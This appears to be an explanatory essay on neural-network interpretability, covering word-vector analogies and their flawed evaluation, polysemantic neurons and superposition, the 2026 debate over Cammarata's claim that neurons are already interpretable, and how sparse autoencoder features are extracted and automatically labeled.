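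Third, analogies work better when the vectors approximate the logarithm of the ratios than when they approximate the ratios themselves. Without the logarithm, the effects of attributes multiply, so the table also contains patterns for combinations such as "royal and feminine". These patterns distort the offsets as more of them enter the vectors.

The fourth and most surprising observation is that analogies still work even when all co-occurrences of the paired words, such as "king" near "queen", are removed from the training data. Korchinski and colleagues credit this finding to a 2020 study by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos. In their own test, Korchinski and colleagues set the co-occurrences of the pairs to zero in the Wikipedia table, one family of analogies at a time, and accuracy barely fell.

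In the model, eight attributes give 2⁸ = 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 entries. This happens because removing every pair that differs only in one chosen attribute changes just 256 entries, or 0.4% of the table, and the attribute still affects how each word occurs with all the others. Similarly, a network could learn the offset between Paris and France even if the two names never appeared together in its training text, because "Paris" would still appear near "mayor" and "France" near "border".

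Real vocabularies do not contain every combination of attributes, so Korchinski and colleagues also tested an incomplete vocabulary. They kept a random 15% of the words in a version with twelve attributes, which left less than 3% of the table, and added noise, but analogies still worked well.

The independence assumption is still a large simplification. Korchinski and colleagues note that it ignores words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies. Word2vec gives "bank" the same vector in every sentence, whereas a transformer can update the word's vector using the surrounding words. Word vectors also reflect anything else that affects which words appear together, including people's prejudices.

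### Which features training learns first

The eigenvectors also help explain the order in which features appear during training. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the skip-gram objective with a simpler approximation that they could solve exactly. It approximates a slightly different table. If two words occur together r times as often as chance predicts, the entry is

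2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

in the simplest version, instead of log r. The two are almost equal when r is near 1. When two words never occur together, however, the logarithm is minus infinity and the new entry is only −2. This matters because most pairs of words never meet, and a standard compression of the logarithms spends too much of its capacity on them.

Karkada and colleagues showed that this model learns one direction at a time, starting with the eigenvector that has the largest weight. They gave a formula for the case in which the vectors already line up with the eigenvectors at the start. The time to learn direction number m is approximately

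τ = (1/λ) · ln(λ / s²)

where λ is the weight of that eigenvector and s² is the variance of the word vectors along it at the start. With s² = 0.001, a direction with a weight of 10 takes 0.92 units of time and a direction with a weight of 5 takes 1.70. Growth along each direction follows an S-shaped curve, so a feature stays weak for a while, strengthens quickly and then stops.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) found the same ordering in networks that learned facts about living things. The networks learned to distinguish animals from plants before they learned to distinguish birds from fish, because the first distinction explained more of the training data.

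When Karkada and colleagues trained their model on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the first directions it learned each corresponded to a recognizable topic. Linear representations of the more abstract concepts needed for analogies emerged as training continued. Word2vec itself developed in a very similar way, which supports the theory. But the exact solution depends on several simplifications, including a particular weighting of word pairs and a single vector for each word instead of two.

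### Does the analogy score measure the offset?

The theory explains why offsets could be consistent, but a high score on the analogy test may not show that they are. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016), Linzen tested skip-gram vectors without removing the input words from the possible answers, and the method almost never worked. For questions of the form Paris − France + Italy, the closest word was the input in the position of "Italy" in 93% of cases and the input in the position of "Paris" in another 5%.

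A small change to the invented vectors shows how this happens. Suppose Paris were (1, 1, 4, 1), much closer to France. The calculation would give (1, 1, 1, 4), whose similarity is 0.95 to Italy and 0.90 to Rome, so the answer would be "Italy". Excluding the input words would make the answer "Rome" again, even though the offset from France to Paris would be only a fraction of the distance from Italy to Rome.

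The same point can be put more generally. Scale every vector to length 1. "Rome" then beats "Italy" only if

(Rome − Italy) · (Paris − France) > 1 − Rome · Italy

The right-hand side is half the squared length of Rome − Italy, so if the two offsets are equally long, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) broke down the score in a similar way and concluded that the offsets in the test sets are usually not similar enough for the arithmetic to work unaided. The offsets may still have something in common. In 300 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so even an angle of 70 degrees would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

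A person answering the question would also rule out "Italy", as Linzen acknowledged, but a rule built into the method by the researcher is not evidence about the vectors. Linzen therefore tested simpler methods that also excluded the input words, to see whether they would get the same answers. One left out France and picked the word closest to Paris + Italy. Another used only Italy and picked the word closest to it. The table gives their overall accuracy for vectors trained with three sizes of context window.

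| Words on each side | Full method | Ignoring France | Italy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The offset contributes, but less than the headline score suggests. The smallest window had the lowest score with the full method, even though it had the strongest evidence for consistent offsets. The averages also hide large differences between relations. For plurals with the five-word window, picking the nearest word was right 70% of the time, since "bananas" tends to be close to "banana". Moving in the opposite direction from the offset was still right 45% of the time.

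Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, also found that success depends on how similar the words already are, and argued against using the test as a benchmark. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) still lists the dependence on nearby words among the method's problems.

### Why capitals do well

With the five-word window, Linzen measured accuracies between 13% and 90%, depending on the relation. Well-known capitals did best, while currencies did poorly.

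The 90% figure comes from questions that go from capital to country, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" When Linzen reversed them, accuracy fell to 53%. Paris − France + Italy ≈ Rome goes in this harder direction. Reversing a question only changes the sign of the offset, so the offset alone cannot explain the drop. Linzen found that accuracy tended to fall most for relations where simply picking the nearest word also became less successful after reversal (a correlation of 0.72). Part of the success with capitals therefore comes from which words happen to lie nearby. A plausible reason is that few words near "Oslo" compete with "Norway" as the answer, while many other countries and cities lie near "Norway".

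Capitals also suit the method because the relation between capital and country is normally one-to-one. For American cities and their states, accuracy was 69% from city to state but 17% from state to city. Linzen explains that because several cities share a state, the offset from Sacramento to California is unlikely to match the offset from Chicago to Illinois. A question that starts from the state also has several reasonable answers, but the test accepts only one. Currencies have a similar problem, since several countries call their currency the dinar.

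In Korchinski and colleagues' model, capitals differ from their countries in much the same way everywhere. News reports and encyclopedias describe capitals as cities with governments, embassies and mayors, and countries as places with borders and exports. Sacramento and Chicago differ from their states in different ways, because Sacramento is a state capital and Chicago is a much larger city that isn't.

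The choice of questions also helps. The set of common capitals has 506 questions, which is the number you get by pairing each of 23 capitals with every other. The names are common, so their vectors are learned from a lot of text. This is a narrow basis for claiming that word vectors represent geography in general.

### Information without a consistent offset

A low analogy score can also be misleading, because a vector may contain information that no shared offset reveals. In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) trained classifiers to recognize individual properties from word2vec vectors, testing them on one left-out word at a time. They started from 638 concepts for which people had listed properties such as "is dangerous", "has wheels" and "is yellow", and crowd workers helped check some of the cases where a property did not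 apply.

A classifier might succeed only because the words with a property resemble one another, as the words for most animals with beaks do. Sommerauer and Fokkens therefore compared the classifiers with a simpler method that only measured how close a word was to the average of the positive examples. If the classifier did well and the simpler method didn't, the vectors probably contained the property itself.

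By this standard, the vectors appeared to capture whether something is dangerous, a property that tigers share with firearms, but not what color it is. Sommerauer and Fokkens called these results preliminary because the data sets were small. They had predicted the difference, reasoning that danger affects what things do, and so what people write about them, while writers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow.

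## Do networks hold more concepts than they have neurons?

One neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds strongly to both cat faces and car fronts. Researchers call it 4e:55, after its layer and position, and it became the standard example of polysemanticity, where one neuron responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. It cast doubt on the idea that neurons in an image network are better units to study than the entries of a word vector, which need not mean anything individually.

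The activation of neuron 4e:55 doesn't reveal whether a picture shows a cat or a car, and ablating the neuron may disrupt recognition of both. If most neurons were like this, studying them one at a time would explain little about the network.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues considered whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars might detect some feature they share. They rejected this because feature visualizations showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny front of a car. Their reading became the accepted one. AISafety.info's introduction for general readers, *What are polysemantic neurons*, explains that the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". In *NeuronScope* (January 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues still described polysemanticity as widespread in language models.

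### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed that training produces such neurons because superposition, the use of overlapping directions, lets a network store more features than it has dimensions. They showed this in a tiny network with artificial data, so they knew exactly which features the input contained.

The input x is a list of feature strengths. The network multiplies it by a matrix W to compress it into fewer numbers, then tries to recover the original list:

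x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b is a list of constants. Each column of W is the direction for one feature, so the entries of WᵀW are the dot products between directions. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to features that the researchers marked as important.

The number of features the network stores depends on sparsity, the share of inputs in which a given feature is absent. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

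We can work out the interference in the pentagon by hand. Suppose the five features, going around the pentagon, are cat, car, teapot, violin and tulip, and that each is either off (0) or fully on (1). Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, the dot products are 0.309 for neighbors and −0.809 for the rest. A picture of a cat would therefore produce a false reading of 0.309 for "car" and "tulip". The constants can remove it. If we lengthen every direction so that its squared length is 1.447, and set each constant to −0.447, a cat gives

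cat: 1.447 × 1 − 0.447 = 1

car and tulip: 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0

teapot and violin: 1.447 × (−0.809) − 0.447 = −1.618, which ReLU turns into 0

The recovery is perfect as long as only one feature is on. With two, it can go badly wrong:

| Features on | Cat | Car | Teapot | Violin | Tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and teapot | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

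In the last row, the network mistakes the cat and the teapot for a car, whose direction lies between theirs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same kind of confusion for lay readers, using an example in which "dog" and "heart" together produce "apple".

Whether this risk is worth taking depends on how often two features are on at once. The next table compares the pentagon above with a network that stores two features perfectly and always guesses the average for the other three. The errors are squared differences, summed over the five features and averaged over inputs.

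| Chance that each feature is on | Inputs with two or more on | Error with the pentagon | Error with two features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.51 | 0.75 |

Most concepts are rare, as few sentences or photographs involve a teapot, for example. Larger networks also have room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 0.03.

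Superposition would explain 4e:55 directly. Suppose the two dimensions of the pentagon were neurons and "cat" lay along the first one. That neuron would respond strongly to cats and weakly to cars and tulips, only because of where those directions happened to land. (The compressed layer of the toy model has no nonlinear step, so its units aren't strictly neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version that had one, and it too developed neurons that responded to several features.)

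The toy model proves that superposition can benefit a network. It can't show that real networks rely on it, because the model's features were mostly independent by design and had nothing in common for the network to use. Cats, foxes and cars share shapes, textures and surroundings, so a network with too few neurons could instead group similar things together.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

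Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible cause of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates the two because people often equate them.

Mixed units can occur without superposition. The invented "cat" and "indoors" directions didn't overlap, yet both contributed to the third entry of the activation vector. If that entry were a neuron, it would look polysemantic simply because neither direction lined up with an axis.

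A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A comment on the same post imagines researchers who find a unit whose activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. They conclude that the unit is polysemantic, but it tracks a single quantity, entropy.

### A cat, a car or a V?

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, made a similar argument about 4e:55 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire on 15 October 2026. He says that he and much of the field had misread the main evidence for superposition.

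Cammarata now thinks 4e:55 detects a V shape, which appears in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also excite the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata had studied InceptionV1 for thousands of hours, but says he saw the pattern within about five seconds of asking what single thing the neuron might detect.

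The examples that don't activate the neuron are the more useful part of this evidence. A dobermann resembles a cat more than a bullet train does, so a neuron for cats and cars should respond more to the dobermann, while a V detector should respond more to the train. But a pure V detector wouldn't explain the eyes, whiskers and furry legs in the original visualizations. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V in common. The two readings are therefore less opposed than the headlines suggested. The neuron may respond most to a V that also has the details of a cat or a car.

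*Zoom In* also presented a circuit in which a neuron for cars seemed to spread its signal across several neurons for dogs. The paper introduced the word "superposition" to describe this case. The idea was that the network stored the car signal among the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and says he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

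This objection matters more than the one about 4e:55, because superposition works as storage only if later parts of the network use what is stored. If a car raises the activations of five dog neurons but no later part of the network treats that pattern as a car, the pattern has no use.

### Neurons that branch

Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing during training and then branches out to related things. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

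He traces the idea to a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which he helped write. The paper's CLIP neurons fit the description fairly well, since the Trump neuron also responds weakly to Mike Pence.

The two explanations differ on what a network does when it has too few neurons. Under superposition, it combines unrelated things in the same neurons because they rarely occur together. Under recursive generalization, its neurons represent broader categories. For example, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for particular kinds.

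Cammarata tested this by training versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. He reports that their neurons were broadly understandable at every size and that the smaller networks had coarser categories rather than arbitrary mixtures. He had also changed the architecture while keeping the model's size and training data the same. He could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the original InceptionV1's last layer. After he added improvements that later networks use to help deep layers learn, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

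If lack of room had caused the mixed neurons, a change that added no room should not have removed them. Cammarata concludes that the original layer had instead learned badly. When he retrained the old architecture and tracked its least understandable neurons, they spread into neighboring concepts rather than distant ones. This is good evidence about one image classifier, provided that other people agree with his judgment of which neurons are easy to interpret.

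Cammarata found a more surprising case in a language model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. One neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the addresses were encoded in Base64, and decoding them revealed "pr" words. Translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

### How the audits counted

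In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In older networks, a neuron's activation is zero or positive, or only slightly negative. In Qwen3-32B, each neuron computes two weighted sums, a "gate" value g and an "up" value u, and combines them:

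a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into nearly zero. The gate therefore largely determines whether the neuron is active, and u determines the sign. If g is 4, the activation is 11.8 when u is 3 and −11.8 when u is −3. If g is −4 and u is 3, the activation is only −0.2.

The neuron then multiplies its activation a by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the residual stream. The added vector points along w when a is strongly positive and in the opposite direction when a is strongly negative. These two cases are the neuron's poles, and they can have different functions.

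Counting poles makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would, because a neuron with one function at its positive end and an unrelated function at its negative end counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and the two ends of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles, and some of those would still have two different functions.

Many readers compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI produced the earlier figure by studying GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and explained what the neuron responded to. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and a score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. By the most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons passed.

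The 2023 project measured how well one language model could describe a neuron and then simulate it, while the 2026 audit assessed how many main jobs a pole has. A neuron with a single clear job would fail the 2023 test if GPT-4 described it badly. Mowshowitz, who otherwise thinks well of the essay, also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

Cammarata has looked at GPT-2 XL again. Hindustan Times reports that, with current AI tools, he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning. Allowing only for sampling error, the true share is between about 66% and 74%. The model's weights haven't changed since 2019, so the whole increase from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and a different standard, though it is hard to say how much comes from each.

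The standard matters most for weak activations. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic*, which also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it represents one concept or three depends on how weak an activation one counts. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on such thresholds and cautions against relying too heavily on any single score.

### How loose is "one job"?

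One OpenAI employee wrote that people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history", but interpretability researchers were mostly calmer. OpenAI was an interested party, since The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that it had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay's standard for a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

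The "do it yourself" example shows why this objection is serious. Each step from "iy" is small, but the chain ends at something that has little to do with "iy". A long enough chain of small steps, or a long enough description, can connect almost any two concepts. Cammarata describes one neuron as tracking the righteousness people feel when a cheap purchase outperforms a more expensive one. That could be a real feature that people have no word for, or it could be a description that happens to fit the examples.

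Cammarata replies that calling a neuron polysemantic often reflects the observer's view of which meanings are similar. He would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as having a few grouped meanings, because they are similar within the network. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless someone can measure that similarity without first looking at which meanings the neuron groups together.

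Nanda has another objection, which would hold even if every neuron had one clear job. Neurons act in combination, so knowing part of what each one does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could mean something quite different, and dangerous, when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A harmless case has already occurred in CLIP, which often recognized San Francisco without having a neuron for it.

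### What neurons do to the output

Measuring what neurons do in the network is one way to avoid the argument over labels. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for circuits in language models. A good circuit has few units and still accounts for the model's behavior. Many researchers had switched from neurons to sparse-autoencoder features as the units because they assumed that a computation spreads over too many neurons to follow. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits made of these features.

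This work comes from outside Goodfire, which makes it valuable support for studying neurons directly. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because a neuron could belong to one small circuit for cats and another for cars, and each circuit would look simple when studied alone.

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's activations and which later neurons used them, then grouped the results into distinct roles, or "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. But some neurons were polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare mode for tornadoes.

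Tigges and colleagues also tested whether weak activations matter. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the neurons they studied on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. A neuron had most of its influence when its activation was in the top or bottom 3% of its range. This gives Cammarata some justification for judging neurons by their strong activations. But an average error can hide larger damage to particular abilities, and superposition would produce the kind of faint, widespread overlap that such a threshold removes.

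They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A model that saw only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that any such repair could achieve. This was for strong activations only.
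- The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These are much better tests than asking whether a description sounds right, because a wrong description would fail them. But a description can still score high accuracy while missing a second thing the neuron responds to. Suppose half of the test passages activate the neuron, and a tenth of those do so for a reason the description omits. A judge who gets every other passage right would still score 95%.

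At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). Anthropic researchers had earlier done much to establish superposition as the standard explanation. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable features in a one-layer language model. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

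Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is a clear example of polysemanticity, but in both cases its negative pole pushes the model towards the word "John".

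Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In the pentagon, by contrast, anything that pushes the activation towards "cat" also pushes it a little towards "car" and "tulip". If real neurons mostly worked like that, their contributions should look mixed far more often. But the estimate depends on the method for translating a vector into concepts, and a method that highlights the strongest concept could miss a faint second one.

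Neurons are also imperfect detectors in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A trained classifier can combine many neurons, so the gap suggests that no small set of neurons holds all the relevant information. That fits superposition, but it would also happen if "harmful" were a broad category with many specific neurons under it.

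### More neurons than dimensions

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, language models would still have superposition. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons in 48 layers, and all of them write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. If 70% of them have one main meaning, that is about 215,000 neurons, each with its own vector. Many will duplicate or refine one another, but if even one in a hundred stood for a separate concept, there would be about 2,150 concepts in a stream with room for only 1,600 directions at right angles.

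The directions in the residual stream must then overlap, which is superposition in the original sense of more features than dimensions. Sparsity makes the overlap tolerable, as in the pentagon, because only a few of the concepts come up at any one token. So a language model can have neurons that each have one clear function and still store more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. Researchers still dispute whether single neurons also represent unrelated concepts, and how often.

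### Telling the two explanations apart

Superposition and recursive generalization lead to different predictions about which concepts share a neuron. In the pentagon, "car" and "violin" could swap places without changing the average error. If real neurons mix concepts because of superposition, which concepts they mix should be largely a matter of luck. Researchers could test this by training the same network many times from different random weights and comparing the neurons that respond to cat faces in each copy. Under superposition, such a neuron might also respond to cars in one copy, teapots in another and violins in a third. If these neurons responded to cars much more often than expected by chance, cats and cars would have to share something that the network uses.

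The order in which a neuron acquires its responses can also help distinguish recursive generalization from superposition. Recursive generalization predicts intermediate steps, such as "diy" between "iy" and "do it yourself". Under superposition, an unrelated response could appear without intermediate steps. Researchers can check this by saving copies of a network during training, and Cammarata says that the neurons he has followed do acquire their responses in such steps. The check would be stronger evidence if researchers chose the neurons at random and wrote down beforehand what would count as a step.

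Nanda's objection calls for a control on the people or models that do the labeling. One could take neurons that seem to have two jobs, shuffle the second jobs among them, and ask judges to name what the jobs in each pair have in common without telling them which pairs are real. If the judges found a convincing link for the shuffled pairs nearly as often as for the real ones, the links would be very weak evidence that a neuron's two jobs are related. The work on curve detectors suggests a simple experiment for 4e:55. Researchers could show the network drawings of V shapes at different angles, with no fur, whiskers or headlights, and compare the neuron's response with its response to cats whose outlines they had rounded off.

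## How are concepts extracted from a language model, and can the results be trusted?

A probe can find a direction for "cat" in a language model, but only if someone has chosen to look for that concept. To find concepts that nobody has chosen in advance, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. The directions are unlabeled, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

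### Rewriting one activation

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths, one for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b′

Here eᵢ holds the encoder's weights for feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and bᵢ and b′ are constants. The dictionary usually has many more features than x has dimensions. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

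‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) multiplies each strength by the length of its feature's direction, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long.

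Suppose the activations have two dimensions and training has produced a dictionary of three directions:

cat: (1, 0)

indoors: (0.6, 0.8)

tax: (−1, 0)

A sentence about a cat asleep on a sofa gives x = (3.6, 0.8). With suitable encoder weights and all constants at zero, the strengths are

cat: (1, −0.75) · (3.6, 0.8) = 3.6 − 0.6 = 3

indoors: (0, 1.25) · (3.6, 0.8) = 1

tax: (−1, 0.75) · (3.6, 0.8) = −3.6 + 0.6 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0

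The decoder then gives 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 0.8), which is the original activation. Dot products with the directions themselves would have given 3.6 for "cat" and 2.8 for "indoors", instead of 3 and 1, because the two directions overlap. The encoder's weights differ from the directions to correct for this overlap.

Strengths of 4, 1 and 1 would reproduce the activation just as well, since the extra "cat" cancels the "tax", but the penalty rules this solution out. If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 1.2 for this solution and 0.8 for the one with two active features.

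The penalty also makes strengths too low, which researchers call shrinkage. For example, lowering "cat" from its correct value of 3 to 2.9 adds 0.01 to the reconstruction error but takes 0.02 off the penalty, so training lowers it. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths for each input.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field used sparse codes to explain what simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used them to find features in a one-layer language model, including features for Arabic script and DNA sequences. It wasn't clear that the method would work on a model people actually used.

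Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the layers of neurons, so training takes less compute. It also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, which helps if the model builds a feature across several layers.

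They trained three dictionaries:

| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger produced only about 11 times as many working features, because a larger share of the features were dead. A feature counts as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

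On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance, so a reconstruction that always gave the average activation would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. We can't tell from explained variance alone whether the missing part, up to 35%, is noise or thousands of rare concepts.

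The features did not simply duplicate neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. But Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct answer to compare their dictionaries with. They wanted features that people could understand and that the model used, but they could measure only reconstruction and sparsity.

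### How a feature gets its label

People can describe a few hundred features by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly. With millions of features, researchers give this job to a language model, as OpenAI did with the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They often also give the model passages in which the feature was not active, for comparison.

The next step is to score how well the description predicts the feature's activations. One way is OpenAI's method, called simulation, which compares predicted activations with the real ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe two cheaper ways:

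- In detection, a language model reads the description and picks out the passages that contain an activating token.
- In fuzzing, the researchers mark tokens in each passage, and the language model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature.

Automated labels are often rough. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) labeled every feature in two dictionaries of about 32,000 each. They tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average detection score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

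A label based on a feature's strongest activations may also fail to fit weaker ones. Templeton and colleagues examined four features with simple labels and had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activations of each feature matched its label. The strongest activations matched very well. But the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transport infrastructure responded most strongly to things like trains and tunnels, but also weakly to repair instructions about which through-holes to use.

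Suppose a feature labelled as representing the bridge is active on 1,000 tokens. The 100 tokens that activate it most strongly all refer to the bridge, but only 300 of the other 900 do. Someone who reads only the top 20 examples will find no errors in the label, though it is wrong for 60% of the tokens.

Templeton and colleagues give several possible reasons for weak, off-topic activations. The strength might reflect how confident the model is that the concept is present, the feature might cover related ideas, or the dictionary might have separated the features badly. They argue that strong activations affect the model's behavior most, and Tigges and colleagues found the same for neurons. This is a fair defense of the labels as descriptions, but a weaker defense of using the features as detectors.

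A feature can also fail to activate when its label applies. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied a feature of Google's Gemma-2-9B labeled "mentions of living rooms". They measured its AUC, the chance that the feature activates more strongly on a random sentence containing the phrase than on a random sentence without it. The AUC was 0.99 for English sentences but 0.64 after they translated the sentences into French, and the feature did not activate at all on the French for "living room".

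Some automated labels are wrong. One feature distinguished places in Italy from other places with an AUC of 0.989, but its label referred to the names of researchers and scientific authors. Someone searching the dictionary for "Italy" could easily miss this feature.

### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether a high label score shows that a feature came from the model's learned computation. If it does, scores should fall sharply when the model's weights are random. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. They then trained new sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations and had a language model label 100 features from each.

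In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every depth tested. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

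The text itself can explain most of why an autoencoder finds interpretable features in a network with random weights. Even in such a network, each word has its own input vector, and most words are rare. If the random layers preserve some of that pattern, the autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "cat". The feature's label will be clear and correct, even though the network has learned nothing about cats.

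Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how many different tokens activated each feature. A feature active only on "cat" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features there depend less on particular words. In the random models, it stayed low. The trained features therefore differed from the random ones, but the label score didn't measure the difference. Entropy isn't sufficient by itself either, because the control with new vectors for every word also had high entropy.

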